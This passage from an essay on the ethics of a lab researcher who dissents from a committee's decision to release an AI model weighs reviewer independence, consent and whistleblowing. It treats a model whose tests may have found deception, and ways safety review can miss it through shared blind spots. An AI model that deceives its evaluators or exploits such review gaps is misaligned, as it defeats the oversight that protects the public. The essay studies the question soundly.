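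This should change her estimate a lot. If she still thinks the danger is 50% likely, she is treating the reviewers as if they knew nothing. But the result depends heavily on how independent they are, as the table shows.

| What the reviewers report | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Five independent reviewers all say it is safe | 1.4% |
| Four independent reviewers say it is safe and one says it isn't | 7.3% |
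| Five reviewers say it is safe, but four of them are repeating the fifth | 30% |
| Five say it is safe, with a 10% chance that they share a blind spot | 29% |
| Nine independent reviewers all say it is safe | 0.05% |
| Nine say it is safe, with a 10% chance that they share a blind spot | 42% |

A blind spot here means something that makes every model look safe to every reviewer, such as a test that cannot detect the behaviour in question. A 10% chance of such a blind spot raises the remaining danger from 1.4% to 29%, almost as high as with a single reviewer.

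Under those conditions, unanimous approval from nine reviewers is also less reassuring than from five. If each reviewer is right only 70% of the time, nine working independently would all approve a safe model only about 4% of the time, so when they do all approve, a shared blind spot becomes a more likely explanation.

Suppose the dissenter would accept at most a 0.1% chance that a model is dangerous. She would then need nine independent reviewers to agree that it is safe, since agreement among eight would leave a chance slightly above 0.1%. No lab could require nine unanimous votes, because it would reject about 96% of its safe models. It could instead use a larger panel, since a vote of 17 to 8 is as strong evidence as a vote of nine to zero. More accurate reviewers would be better still, since three who are each right 95% of the time would be enough if they agreed. Even a 0.1% chance may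 be too high if the harm is large enough. A lab that took that risk with each of 20 models would have about a 2% chance of releasing at least one unsafe model.

These calculations are related to the jury theorem, which Condorcet proved in 1785. It shows that if voters are independent and each is slightly better than chance, a majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Estlund declines to base democracy on it, because voters who share a prejudice can easily do worse than chance. Reviewers at a lab could have the same problem. They may have trained in the same places, and they read the same test results and often own shares in the company. If their shared assumptions made them right only 40% of the time about a new kind of danger, five unanimous approvals should raise the dissenter's estimate that the approval is wrong from 50% to 88%.

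Nobody knows whether real reviewers are right 70% of the time, and a lab can't wait for catastrophes to find out. The lab could give reviewers a set of models, some with a deliberately planted hidden fault and some without, and count how many they judge correctly. This test wouldn't show how well they judge dangers nobody has thought of, but it would give dissenters a better reason to trust the reviewers than their seniority.

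A lab that keeps its reviewers' record secret weakens its claim that the researcher is obliged to comply, even if the record is excellent. Placani reads Raz as holding that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, asks whether Raz also requires them to hold such a belief. On either reading, secrecy makes the requirement harder to meet.

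### Limits when the harm is grave

Estlund says that wrong verdicts bind people only "within limits", but he doesn't specify them. A wrongful conviction is terrible, but it mostly harms one person and a court may later reverse it. A 1.4% chance of killing 5,000 people is 70 expected deaths, and deaths can't be reversed. It seems odd that a procedure good enough to bind a jailer should also bind someone in the researcher's position.

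Raz's critics also make the broader complaint that his theory justifies too much. *The Limits of Razian Authority* considers two versions. Kenneth Himma says Raz sets no limits on what a legitimate authority may order, and the essay answers that Raz did set some, though reluctantly. It gives more weight to Scott Hershovitz's objection that Raz can't deny legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator. An expert lab that outsiders can't vote out or overrule raises a similar worry, even if it judges risk very well.

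Believing that a decision will be catastrophic can't be enough to exempt someone from deferring to it. If it were, the most alarmed person would always be free to act, which would bring back the unilateralist's curse in the cases where mistakes do the most harm. Executives who believed that a delay would lead to deaths could also use the exemption to skip the review.

Under a better limit, the graver and less reversible the possible harm, the more accurate and independent the review must be before its result binds anyone who disagrees. A decision by five real reviewers might bind the researcher if the worst case is an embarrassing product failure, but not if it is thousands of deaths. She and the committee could still disagree about the reviewers' accuracy, but they could look for evidence of it, whereas they can't easily settle whose fear is more justified.

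Reversibility also affects which mistakes are worse. A lab that wrongly holds a model back loses time, but it can usually release the model later. This favours caution, but only up to a point, because delay also deprives people of the model's benefits in the meantime, and a less careful rival may release its own model.

### People who never agreed to the risk

The researcher signed an employment contract, but the people she worries about did not. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz discusses critics who think legitimate political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, perhaps based on consent or community membership. Stephen Darwall (2011) objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that the prospect of acting better is the wrong kind of reason to give someone authority over you. A stranger who gives excellent financial advice doesn't thereby gain the right to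 control your savings. If either objection is right, the committee's skill may give the public a reason to trust its judgement without giving the lab a right to put them at risk.

Estlund argues that authority doesn't always require actual consent. If it would be morally wrong to refuse consent to an authority, people who refuse, or who were never asked, can be bound as if they had agreed. He thinks it would be wrong to refuse consent to a decent jury system where there was no other criminal justice. But an outsider wouldn't obviously be wrong to refuse consent to a release committee appointed by the company, because she could reasonably prefer a public regulator or a panel that gains nothing from the launch. So the argument supports the lab's authority less than it supports a court's.

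A defender of the lab could point out that no dangerous activity has everyone's consent. Airlines, for example, fly over houses without asking the people inside. But airlines follow safety rules set by public authorities, which gives people on the ground some control over the risk. AI labs increasingly face such rules too, and a lab's claim is stronger where a law sets a real limit on risk and someone enforces it. A law that mainly requires a company to publish and follow its own limits is a weaker substitute for consent.

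The researcher also has no more claim to speak for the public than the committee does. Nobody elected her, and many outsiders might accept the risk in return for better medicine. Bostrom and colleagues raise a related problem about who should vote on a risky project. In their example, two of the three people able to carry out the project favour it, but millions of others would be affected, and nearly all of them oppose it. They say it may seem morally better to count everyone affected, but leave the question open. The public's lack of consent gives the researcher a reason to want someone who answers to the public to see her results, but not the right to decide in the committee's place.

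### When fairness keeps people quiet

MacCoun describes a case in which the lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but one of them thought his client might reject it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then accepted the settlement. MacCoun also recalls an insurance executive who asked him how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

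These stories illustrate his warning that authorities can easily use the appearance of fairness to make people accept bad results. He compares this to what the sociologist Erving Goffman called "cooling the mark out", when con artists console a victim so that he goes home quietly. Goffman noticed that ordinary institutions do something similar when they give people a consolation title or a transfer. A lab could do it by inviting its most persistent critic to join an advisory group that never changes a decision.

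The woman in the courtroom may not have lost anything, though, since the settlement might have been a good one and she got a hearing she wanted. A hearing doesn't trick people if it helps them accept a reasonable decision.

For the researcher, it matters whether the hearing could have changed the decision and whether she has an accurate idea of how likely that was. MacCoun suggests comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it actually does. A lab could ask staff how often they think an objection changes or delays a release, then compare their answers with the actual rate. If they guess one in four and the true figure is one in 40, some of them are probably deferring because they overestimate how often objections work, an error that suits the company. People outside the lab get nothing from the hearing either way, so it can't compensate them for the risk, however much it comforts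 the researcher.

### Staying, refusing, leaving and disclosing

Even if the committee's decision doesn't bind her, the researcher still has to decide what to do. In the 1980s, the philosopher Richard De George developed the standard account of whistleblowing ethics. He thought an employee may go public if the company's product or policy will seriously harm the public and she has told her superior, then tried the company's other internal channels, up to the board if necessary. She *must* go public only if she also has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm at an acceptable risk to herself.

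Davis, in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues that this theory doesn't fit what we know about real whistleblowers and faces "a flood of exceptions". Many whistleblowers reveal wrongdoing that has already happened, or fail to prevent any harm, and suffer badly for it. Davis thinks the point of whistleblowing is to avoid complicity. On his account, someone must speak out if she justifiably and correctly believes that her organisation is doing something seriously wrong, and that her own work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows.

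| Choice | De George: preventing harm | Davis: avoiding complicity |
|---|---|---|
| Staying | Useful while internal routes remain open | Easier to defend if her work makes the model safer than if it makes the release possible |
| Refusing a task | Prevents harm only if nobody else will do the task | Ends her part in that task |
| Leaving | Warns nobody unless she explains why | Ends her future part, but the lab can still use her past work |
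| Disclosing | Permitted after internal routes fail; required only with convincing evidence and a good chance of success | Required if silence would make her work part of a serious wrong |

De George would probably permit, but not require, the researcher to disclose once she had gone to the board. She has documented evidence, but the committee saw it and wasn't convinced. If five independent reviewers had also seen it and disagreed with her, she would struggle to argue that it would convince an impartial observer. The two days before launch are a problem for his theory, because she can't work through every internal route in that time. It would be unreasonable to hold that against her if the company set the timetable.

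Under Davis's account, a lot depends on whether the release is a wrong or only a mistake. A committee that weighed the dissenter's evidence honestly but misjudged the odds hasn't obviously done anything seriously immoral. Ignoring the evidence to meet a launch date would be seriously immoral, and knowingly imposing a large risk on people who had no say might be too. The dissenter's job also matters, because if the lab will cite her tests to show that the model is safe, she is helping to reassure people. That gives her a stronger reason to correct the record than a colleague who only heard about the problem.

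Refusing to work on the release is the easiest choice for a dissenter to justify. It doesn't impose her judgement on anyone if a colleague can do the work, so the unilateralist's curse hardly applies, and even a fair committee has a weak claim to make someone take part in what she believes could kill people. If nobody else can do the task, her refusal works as a veto, and she should be more careful about using it. Secretly sabotaging the release would be much worse, because she would be overruling everyone while preventing them from finding out or correcting her.

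Leaving is similar, but it is a bigger sacrifice and also ends her influence. Joseph Rotblat, whom Bostrom and colleagues discuss, left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German nuclear threat and underestimated the chance that America would use the bomb. But leaving couldn't take back the discovery he had earlier shared with colleagues, which had helped to start Britain's bomb project. Staying makes more sense for someone whose work could still reduce the danger, as long as she checks from time to time whether it does.

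Disclosure is the hardest case, and much depends on who receives it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) distinguishes reports inside an organisation, to a supervisory authority, and to the public through the media, and says the last raises the most ethical questions. If the researcher tells a regulator, she gives the evidence to somebody who can judge it, keep it confidential and represent people outside the company, and she doesn't decide herself whether the model is released. That answers much of the objection to acting alone. A leak to the press is harder to limit or undo, especially if it includes details that would help someone misuse the model.

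Deference can also protect the wrong people. In an earlier version of their paper *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) pointed out that their principle could make powerful groups more powerful, and that society may be better off if mafia bosses find it hard to cooperate. They also discussed Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them, while the Americans who might have voted in favour didn't know what the papers contained. If outsiders' likely votes count, Ellsberg may have been right to go ahead.

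*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues from the paper's concession that history doesn't clearly support conformity. Bostrom and colleagues say we may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also accept that if something else already discourages people from acting alone, the curse may only bring the amount of unilateral action closer to the right level. That could well be true of labs, where a leaker risks her job, her friends and perhaps her shares. If only one in ten of the employees who thought they should leak the document did so, the chance of a harmful leak in the ten-person example would fall from 65% to about 10%, but the chance of a useful leak would fall too.

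Estlund's work suggests one more case for going public. He argues that when one side uses its power to distort a debate, the other side may sometimes have to apply pressure of its own to restore the result an honest debate would have reached. If the lab had told the public that its tests found no deception, the researcher would have a strong reason to contradict it publicly, especially if no regulator would act in time. She could say what the tests found without explaining how to reproduce it.
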